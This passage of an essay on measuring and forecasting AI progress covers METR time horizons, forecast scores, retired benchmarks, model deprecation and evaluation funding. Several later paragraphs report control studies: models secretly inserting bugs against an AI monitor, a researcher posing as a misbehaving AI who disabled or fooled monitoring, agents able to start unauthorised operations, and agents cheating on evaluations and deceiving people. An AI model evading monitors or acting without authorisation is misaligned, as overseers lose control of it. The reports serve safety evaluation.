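| Since 2023, METR's version 1.1 | 131 | 41 |

In November, METR estimated the time horizon of the best recent models at about 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run slope had predicted less than half of that, and Cotra's median forecast was 40% too low. Extrapolating the 2025 slope gave a forecast that was about right, though slightly low.

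In this case the older readings made the forecast worse, but Cotra had good reason to doubt the recent slope. If METR had taken six readings in 2025, two months apart and as noisy as those in the earlier worked example, the two slopes would have differed by only 1.3 standard errors. With monthly readings, they would have differed by 1.9. Cotra needed more readings from 2025 to choose between the slopes, and a longer history would have helped little.

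In March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which would take a doubling every three and a half months. Some of Cotra's evidence came from the series itself. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. The rest came from demonstrations outside the series, in which AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Such demonstrations resemble one-off evaluations, and they gave Cotra evidence that a nearly saturated test could not provide.

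So far the revision looks like an overcorrection, though METR could still add a stronger model before the year ends. The 40-hour figure in METR's November update is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect a result at least that high one time in five. The 12-hour reading was also sensitive to which tasks were included. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would have grown to about 41 hours by the end of December at a doubling time of 131 days.

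Nobody can score either forecast precisely, because METR changed its tasks in between and, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimates for week-long tasks are twice the true times, the real horizon is 20 hours and Cotra's January median was slightly high, but if they are half the true times, the horizon is 80 hours and the March revision looks much better. Cotra warned in March that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure models through the end of the year.

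### Curves that were too slow and too fast

A related forecast, of the no-CoT time horizon, failed within months despite drawing on data from 2019 to April 2026. This horizon is the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought"). The researchers' median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model nearly saturated their tasks, but even its lower end is more than double the 2028 forecast.

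Other forecasters read the METR series and expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a curve on which each doubling comes sooner than the last. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Models did not reach three hours until April 2026.

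### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events). Todd also scored his own forecasts, including those he made for LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

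| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

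The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd attributes the earlier misses to the same problem that affected Cotra's January forecast. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the early part of S-shaped curves, where a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

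Todd's results don't show that trend extrapolation beats judgment, because both his answer and the typical answer could have come from extending a trend line. Extending GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes from August 2025 to the end of 2026 gives 2.8 hours at the 2024 pace, almost exactly the typical answer, and 5.7 hours at the 2025 pace, almost exactly Todd's.

Todd also scored most of the forecasts before they were due. By October a forecast for December can already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high, so early scoring makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. Todd says one of his own forecasts, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies, may turn out too high. The misses in mathematics and programming are too large for early scoring to explain, and some of the predicted results came a year or more early.

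Forecasts can also be accurate when there is hardly any series to extend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The best score on FrontierMath had been 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% after. The median forecast was 40%, higher than Todd expected by the end of 2026, and the result was 40.7%. The survey was less accurate on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

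None of this evidence compares extrapolation directly with judgment. Epoch AI tested eight curves against one another, and the survey included no mechanical forecast for comparison. A fair test would require fixing a rule in advance, such as "extend the slope of the last twelve months", and scoring it alongside a human panel on the same questions and dates.

### A thirtyfold gap inside the companies

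All of these scores compare forecasts with the measured values. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the measurement itself is misleading. He takes data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, and estimates the length of real task at which their models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons he derives from benchmark scores for the same models are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

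Those longer figures are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, so they could be wrong even if METR's chart is right. A rough check supports the smaller of the two ratios. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon. If the same fraction applies to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR also tried alternative curves, which can double 80% horizons and would widen the gap.

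Naam also gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these are much weaker. Both compare the company's internal figure with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. By the same rule of thumb, that model would have a 50% horizon of nearly 150 hours, far above anything METR reported in November.

The internal figures need more care. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at a researcher's request and that task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI excludes cases with an uncertain outcome. The November sequel reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. This average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*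 (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, such as a request that depends on a missing file. Critics raised this with Naam. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its true value, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. METR removes flawed tasks from its set, but OpenAI's researchers presumably don't check every request first.

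Nine and 16 minutes are also in the range where Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If real work behaves similarly, a small improvement in reliability could raise the horizon from 16 minutes to 30 and nearly halve Naam's ratio.

At 50% success the gap is smaller but still large. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, which is 13 to 20 times shorter than the working week METR estimated. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task lengths, since METR times newcomers to a project and OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the code, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap this way. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

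### Level and slope on real work

How the gap affects forecasts depends on whether it is growing. If real-work horizons are 33 times shorter than METR's but also double every 3.6 months, they are five doublings, or about 18 months, behind. A forecaster could then keep METR's slope and shift the trend line 18 months later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

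OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest otherwise. If we again assume GPT-5's success curve, the horizon must grow about 3.6-fold for the success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 23% to 46%. OpenAI's agents made that gain in seven months, which implies a doubling time of just under four months, close to METR's. Both findings could be right if some requests were impossible, because these would hold down the 80% horizon while success on longer tasks kept rising. It is also possible that most of the growth came before June. OpenAI's monthly figures for each task length, along with a hand-checked sample of failed requests, would help to settle the question.

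Cotra also questions what a long time horizon means. People routinely divide a project of several months among a team, though they can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving, and a forecast of its horizon would be a poor guide to its limits. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

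A benchmark can also be more informative than forecasters expect, as happened in mathematics. AI began solving important open problems in the same year that it nearly saturated FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between the two. Naam's thirtyfold discount would have been badly wrong for mathematics, though some discount was needed for everyday research at OpenAI.

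Forecasters need a record of real work alongside the benchmark series to know what discount to apply. OpenAI has started one, but it covers less than a year. Researchers are also giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improve, so a flat success rate could hide progress unless OpenAI keeps a fixed sample of old requests and gives them to each new model.

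## AI measurement projects that ended and what can be recovered afterwards

OpenAI's record of real work will help forecasters only if OpenAI keeps it going. Several earlier projects for tracking AI stopped within a few years, most of them without a public explanation.

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, started an AI measurement project that has since ended. EFF described it as an experiment and wanted to learn which kinds of AI it should start dealing with as a matter of law, politics and technical safety. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected published scores for image recognition, chess, Atari games, speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension in one public notebook, with support from the Open Philanthropy Project. Eckersley and Nasser took many figures from lists that other people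 kept, and entered or corrected much of the data by hand. The notebook still lists dozens of vision results that nobody imported.

EFF has not updated the project since 2017. It keeps the notebook online for historical interest, gives no reason for stopping and names no successor. Little was lost, because the scores came from published papers, so anyone willing to do the work could update the tables.

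From 2018, the website Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019 and closed it on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. Codesota, a site competing to replace it, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that it had 9,327 leaderboards by then and that Meta gave no warning. Meta does not appear to have explained the closure.

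Most of the data survived because the project had kept a public copy. The *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, contains the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code, taken from files dated the end of July 2025. Material that users had uploaded to the site was less safe. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud reports receiving no notice of the shutdown and being unable to find datasets from a 2019 research challenge.

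The day after PapersWithCode closed, Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to replace it, but at first the old address led only to a page of trending papers. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels (2026), a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes reviving the leaderboards in May 2026. This left a gap of about ten months in the record, which the new site can fill from papers published during that time.

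### A leaderboard that ran its own tests

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard differed in that its staff ran the tests themselves. They started it in 2023 after failing to reproduce the scores developers published for their own models. Every model got the same questions in the same order, with the same version of the test software.

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several tests, some models had probably trained on the questions, and some tests contained errors. The six new benchmarks were harder, and Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores. On a test with two choices per question, a raw score of 50%, which is what guessing earns, now counted as zero.

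The scale changed completely between the two versions. Hugging Face archived the results of about 7,400 models from the first version and ran leading models from it on the new tests. A forecaster could use the models scored on both versions to splice them, though Hugging Face itself began a new ranking.

The second version lasted less than a year. In a post on the platform on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists it as an archived project, with more than 11,000 models evaluated. Hugging Face explained the reset in detail but seems never to have published a reason for the retirement.

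No single project replaced the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* directs readers to volunteer-run leaderboards and to scores published alongside each model. burtenshaw thought sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. But having different people produce scores with different setups is close to the problem the leaderboard was meant to solve, and one commenter complained that there was no longer anywhere to compare a home-made model with official figures.

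None of the three organisations gave money as the reason for ending its project, although the leaderboard had limited resources because it ran on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster. Staff time seems to have been the constraint at HELM, a set of language-model tests from Stanford University. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards take no new evaluations from 1 June 2026, and volunteers will maintain the code as best they can.

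### Running an old model on a new test

Eckersley and Nasser suggested a remedy for interrupted series when discussing the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. They considered its scores unstable because the questions changed every year, so they proposed giving each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier years. An evaluator can give new questions to old AI models in the same way years later, much as scientists can analyse stored air, if someone has kept the weights (the numbers that training produced) and still has the software to run them.

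An evaluator who has to link an old test to a new one gets cleaner evidence by running old models on the new test than by running new models on the old one, provided the old models can do at least some of the tasks. The training data of a 2026 model may well include test questions from 2023, a problem that cannot arise when a model that finished training in 2023 takes a test written in 2026.

A month before retiring the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024 on one of its tests, a set of 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The old scoring program had marked many correct answers wrong because it required a fixed closing sentence and did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, under a better program. The scores of Qwen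 models more than doubled. Those of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old program could not read.

If Hugging Face had used the better program only for new submissions, the next DeepSeek model would have looked like a breakthrough. Subtracting the average gain would not have corrected this, because the error was much larger for some model families than for others. Hugging Face instead applied the program to every model, which revised the old scores and kept them comparable with new ones.

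Stored answers are enough to correct a scoring error, much as METR's stored results were enough to recalculate its time horizons in March 2026. But if the test interfered with the answers themselves, the models have to be run again. On the leaderboard's first version, the software cut off a model's answer to a school mathematics problem as soon as the model wrote a colon, so the rest of the answer was never generated and can't be rescored. Some wordy models scored zero on those problems but did decently on the harder ones that replaced them.

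Repeating an old test exactly requires the same software and settings. Hugging Face kept one version of its test program throughout the leaderboard's first year, and people who used newer versions got different scores. A company can also remove a setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the newest version of its interface for programmers, from October 2026, rejects any request that specifies temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Earlier versions still accept it for older models, but not for Claude 4.7 and later. An evaluator whose old readings used a non-default temperature cannot test the new models at that temperature, and would have to rerun the old ones at the default to compare them.

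An error message is easy to notice, but a company could also change the hidden instructions or software behind a model without changing its name, and an evaluator might then mistake the new system for the old one. Repeating a few dozen fixed tasks on the same model every month would give some warning of this at little cost.

### Old models with new tools

Better scaffolds can make an old model look stronger than it did at the time. Suppose a model from 2024 had a time horizon of 30 minutes with a 2024 scaffold and reaches 45 minutes with one from 2026. If the best model of 2026 has a horizon of ten hours, the doubling time is 5.6 months using the first figure and 6.4 months using the second.

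Evaluators can legitimately test old models either with the scaffolds of their time or with a modern one. Using the original scaffolds measures the progress that users saw, including better scaffolds, while using the same modern scaffold throughout comes closer to measuring the progress of the models alone. Backfilling half a series with modern tools and leaving the other half as it was gives a mixture of the two. A modern scaffold may raise an old model's score, but it may also lower it by relying on ways of calling tools that the model never learned. Running at least a few old models with both scaffolds would show how much difference the scaffold makes.

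### Retired models and who can still use them

Models with public weights are the easiest to test again, since a developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Most of the strongest models are available only through their developers' services, and developers withdraw them quickly. Anthropic's retirement dates for most of the Claude models released in 2025 fall 12 to 15 months after release.

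That is short compared with the series forecasters use. In the earlier worked example of changing tests, rerunning the three oldest models gave a more precise growth rate than rerunning the three latest. The oldest model would be about a year old when the new test arrived, so the evaluator would have to run it almost immediately.

In October 2025, Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models that fix the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its existing scores are still usable, but outsiders can no longer run it on new benchmarks through Anthropic. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5, the starting point for Cotra's January forecast, on 22 January 2027. It announced the date on 23 November 2026, giving the 60 days' notice it promises for public models. METR had published results from its new tasks three days earlier. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for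 some of the Claude services they run, so evaluators may have a little longer there.

Developers can preserve a model after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (November 2025), thezvi called these commitments "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

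Outside evaluators cannot do much with this promise yet, because Anthropic did not commit to letting anyone run the stored models. The company acknowledges that researchers can no longer compare newer models with older ones once the older ones are retired, and explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

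The exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic still offers it to paying users of the chat service and to programmers who request access, and intends to approve those requests liberally. An evaluator running hundreds of automated tasks needs the programmers' form of access. Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely for its character and popularity, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. A measurement series would benefit more if one model from each half-year stayed available, even a dull one, or if a few evaluators could privately arrange to run stored models for a week whenever they changed a test.

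The commitment doesn't cover some versions that matter for forecasting. Companies save many intermediate copies, or checkpoints, during training, and Anthropic is not obliged to keep those it neither releases nor uses widely. METR's May 2026 reading came from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so even if the released version stays available, a later test might not measure the same model.

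### Experts who no longer want to work without AI

Time horizons also depend on how long human experts take to complete the tasks. If those experts use AI, their times shrink. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and after two years AI help has halved the human times that evaluators collect for new tasks. The horizons would appear to have doubled five times instead of six, and the measured doubling time would be 4.8 months.

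Evaluators can avoid this by paying people to work unaided, but that is becoming difficult, as METR found in a different kind of study. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and took the new ones 4% less.

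METR (2026) considers those results very weak evidence about the size of the change. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of those who took part told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most, so the true speedup was probably larger than measured.

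METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the cut contributed to the loss of participants, though less than developers' rising expectations of AI did. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions, which might bring some people back. It is also considering assigning fixed tasks, so that participants can't choose which ones to leave out.

However, an evaluator who pays developers to work without AI in 2028 may still not learn how long an expert would have taken in 2024. Developers who have relied on AI for two years may be slower without it than they were in 2024, and younger ones may never have worked without it. The times METR has already recorded remain valid for the tasks they cover. The very long tasks now entering its series are a greater concern, because METR has only estimates for most of them and unaided times become harder to measure each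 year.

### Permanent losses and delays

| What is missing | Can someone recover it? |
|---|---|
| Published scores that nobody compiled | Yes, from the original papers |
| A reading for a model with public weights | Yes, while someone keeps the weights, the test and working software |
| A reading for a retired model whose developer kept the weights | Only if the developer grants access |
| A correct score for stored answers | Yes, without running the model |
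| A reading for a checkpoint that nobody saved | No |
| The speedup that developers got from AI in late 2025 | Only roughly, from stored records of their work |
| Unaided expert times for tasks that nobody timed | Less and less, as experts come to rely on AI |

Even if all the missing measurements can be recovered, they come too late for some purposes. Someone deciding in June whether a new model is safe to release can't use a measurement taken the following March.

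## What a series costs and the case for one-off evaluations

Producing readings in time for a decision costs money every year, and running the models is the cheaper part. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. These should take a day in theory, but a reading takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

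Long tasks cost more because someone has to time people doing them. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt it. Twenty such tasks, with three successful attempts each, would cost $480,000 in pay, not counting failed attempts or the work of designing the tasks. The best recent models have horizons of about 40 hours, so 160-hour tasks leave room for two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the equivalent tasks a year later would take 1,600 hours, and timing them would cost $4.8 million. METR sought about $5 million for all of its capabilities research in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

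A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thinks that METR's existing human times took several researcher-years to collect, and that at some point the time horizon won't be worth maintaining in its original form. As one alternative, the commenter suggests having AI systems estimate how long tasks take people. That would remove most of the work of collecting times, but if the estimates became less accurate for longer tasks, the error would carry over into the trend.

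Other tests need renewing too. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares that the usual kind of benchmark, a set of text-only questions that are easy to grade and take experts several hours, is obsolete. Most of the replacements it proposes take more time and money to build.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides most of Epoch AI's money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, and the table adds up those from Coefficient Giving.

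| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 8.6 |
| 2026, to October | 26.1 |

The 2026 grants make up about 98% of the donations listed for that year, though Epoch AI also earns money from commissioned research. Listed donations fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024, apparently without forcing any cuts. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the roughly $2.9 million it spent in 2024.

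METR has more donors but has ruled some out. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, as METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's chief executive once said in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now rules out these donations, according to its page *Why donate?*. This protects its independence but excludes many people who understand its work and can afford to support it. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, so a cut to the institute's budget could reduce METR's funding too.

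The government institutes have changed their missions more visibly than the nonprofits have. Britain started its institute in 2023 with £100 million. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and directed it towards crime and national security and away from bias. Congress gave its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it, among other things, to assess AI systems from rival countries. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A new minister can redirect such a body within months, which makes it hard to rely on for a ten-year record.

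METR has also shifted its attention without any cut. It used to focus on what AI agents can do, and now also studies whether they might act against people's intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing whole companies is a much more promising way to judge such risks than testing single models at release.

### The case for one-off evaluations

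People who commission evaluations usually need to make a decision, and a doubling time seldom settles it. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A regulator or board member can act on that finding immediately.

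New risks also appear faster than anyone can build series for them. The Star describes METR experiments in which a model does an ordinary job while secretly doing something else, such as inserting a bug into the code, and a second AI tries to catch it. An evaluator that had committed its whole budget to the questions it was studying in 2023 could not have paid for these experiments.

A standing test is also easier to train for than one that nobody has designed yet. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of each task is public, so a company can improve its score by training on similar problems, sometimes without meaning to.

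One-off tests can also be cheap. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI employees laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%. The money that keeps a saturated series going could pay for dozens of tests like this, and some would reveal weaknesses the series cannot detect.

The best recent example is the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. As part of the study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming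 would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that because current models have to write out their reasoning to do difficult tasks, they would have great difficulty evading the monitors.

Anthropic could not have learned this from a chart of time horizons or benchmark scores. The finding identifies a particular weakness and gives companies a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. METR concluded overall that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

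The pilot still relied on standing tests for background. METR judged the agents' abilities partly from six benchmarks, four of them its own, alongside eight open-ended challenges.

METR's autumn study of Anthropic depended even more on a series. Its main result, a rough doubling of Anthropic's pace, changed minds, including among experts. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of METR had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the result compares the past year with the period before it, and METR could not have made that comparison without the earlier readings.

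### How ecologists argued about monitoring

Ecologists had much the same dispute about counting animals and sampling rain. In *Monitoring for conservation* (2006), James Nichols and Byron Williams of the US Geological Survey objected to "surveillance" monitoring, which tracks a population without a prior hypothesis about what might change it. Scientists wait until a decline is statistically significant and then investigate the cause before managers act, by which time the population may be much smaller. Nichols and Williams wanted scientists to begin with competing explanations or management options, work out what each one predicts, and collect the data that would distinguish between them.

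Their criticism applies to much of AI measurement. METR's chart gives no guidance on what to do when horizons reach 100 hours. More loss measurements could not have explained why OpenAI's pretraining loss bent downwards in 2026, but figures for training compute might have.

The analogy is weaker where a series has many users with different questions. An ecologist may be advising one agency on one duck population, but Epoch AI's figures go into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and into Coefficient Giving's analysis of AI timelines, which informs its grant decisions. Google DeepMind uses the method behind the index on its own unreleased models. None of these users would pay for the whole record to answer a single question, but together they may get more value from it than it costs.

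Gary Lovett and eight colleagues defended monitoring in *Who needs environmental monitoring?* (2007). They accepted that some programmes were wasteful, but pointed to successes such as the Keeling curve and the long record of acid rain at Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire. They also argued that monitoring costs little compared with the policies that depend on it. They advised programmes to start from a clear scientific question, keep the measurements consistent and archive the samples.

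The argument about cost is, if anything, stronger for AI. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, and METR's $5 million for capabilities research is 0.005% of just $100 billion. But examples chosen from well-known series that survived can't show how often monitoring is worth its cost. The comparison also fails on upkeep, because a rain collector can measure next decade's rain about as well as this decade's, whereas an AI evaluator has to keep buying harder tests.

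David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed a compromise in *Adaptive monitoring* (2009). Likens had helped to discover acid rain at Hubbard Brook and was one of Lovett's co-authors. They argued that a programme should begin with questions, a model of the ecosystem and a sound statistical design, and then revise its questions and methods as results come in, provided that the revisions do not damage the integrity of the long-term record.

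METR followed that advice fairly closely in January 2026, when it changed its tasks and remeasured the older models. But Lindenmayer and Likens had programmes lasting decades in mind, while METR's original task set and its successor each lasted ten months. At that rate, linking the old test to the new one becomes a regular expense.

Brendan Wintle, Michael Runge and Sarah Bekessy took up the best argument for surveillance in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (2010). Targeted monitoring can test only the explanations that someone has thought of, so it may miss a change that nobody expected. They treated the choice as an investment problem, in which the right split depends on how likely surprises are and how much it is worth to find them early. In its simplest form, surveillance pays if

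chance of an important surprise × benefit of detecting it > cost of surveillance

If a series costs $2 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of revealing something important that a targeted study would miss, each discovery has to be worth more than $20 million to justify the cost. The 10% is necessarily a guess, and people can disagree about it by a factor of ten, so they can each choose a figure that supports what they already believed.

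For AI, a more serious problem is that most series are too narrow to catch many surprises. A survey that counts every bird species can reveal a decline nobody was looking for, but a time horizon measures only one thing. Broader surveillance in AI comes from reading records of what models did during the tests. METR's collection of incidents in which agents overreached or deceived people includes cheating that METR found in its own evaluations, which were meant to measure ability.

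### An evaluator loses 40% of its funds

The effect of a budget cut depends on how an evaluator divides its money. Suppose one has $5 million a year, with these invented costs:

| Item | Cost in a normal year |
|---|---|
| Building and timing longer tasks, and maintaining the software | $1.7 million |
| Six readings at $200,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Three one-off evaluations at $700,000 each | $2.1 million |

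The evaluator already has two years of readings, one every two months, with the same typical error of half a doubling as in the earlier examples. It then loses $2 million in funding for a year before its funding recovers. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four just as the cut begins, and forecasters suspect a change at that date.

The change is worth 1.29 doublings a year. If the forecaster fits a line that can bend at the start of the cut, and SE is the standard error of the change in slope, then

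chance of finding the change = Φ(1.29/SE − 2)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, and the 2 is the earlier threshold of two standard errors. With all six readings in the year of the cut, SE is 0.65 and the chance is 49%. SE rises to 0.74 with three readings, four months apart.

| Choice | Readings that year | One-off evaluations that year | Chance of finding the change by the end of that year | Chance a year later |
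|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel all one-off work | 6 | 0 | 49% | 95% |
| Halve the readings and cancel two one-offs | 3 | 1 | 40% | 90% |
| Stop the series | 0 | 4 | None from the series | 84% |

Measuring fewer models saves little money. Dropping three readings frees $600,000, less than a third of the shortfall, so the evaluator still has to cancel two one-off evaluations. But dropping them lowers the chance of finding the change by only nine percentage points. The choice between the top two rows is roughly a choice between those three readings and one extra one-off evaluation, and most evaluators could probably find a one-off question worth more than the nine points.

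To save money, an evaluator should skip some models before it skimps on the long tasks that make each reading accurate. If every reading in the record had half the error, the chance would be 93% with only three readings in the year of the cut.

Stopping the series frees the most money, enough to cover the whole shortfall and pay for a fourth one-off evaluation. But for a year, nobody can tell from the series whether progress has sped up. The 84% chance of detecting a speed-up a year later also assumes that the old test still works. At a doubling time of four months, horizons grow eightfold during the missing year, so the evaluator may well need a new test when it resumes the series. With no overlap between the tests, the chance falls to 38%. Running the three latest models from before the gap on the new test costs $600,000 and raises the chance to 94%.

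That is higher than the 84% for an unchanged test because the reruns give a second measurement of the models released just before the pace changed. In practice the gain would be smaller, since part of a model's deviation from the trend is real rather than measurement error and would appear in both measurements. The calculation also assumes that switching to the new test changes all scores by the same amount.

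The example leaves out staff, who may matter more than anything it includes. Barnes says hiring is METR's central constraint and blames the pay that AI companies offer. An evaluator that lays off the people who run its series may not find replacements when funding returns.

The result depends most on the $1.7 million for building tasks. If that cost grows tenfold in a year, as timing 1,600-hour tasks would imply, no version of the series is affordable, and the evaluator should stop the series or find a cheaper scale. If companies donate the computing, as they do for METR, readings cost less and there is less reason to drop any of them.

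### Rules for keeping a series affordable

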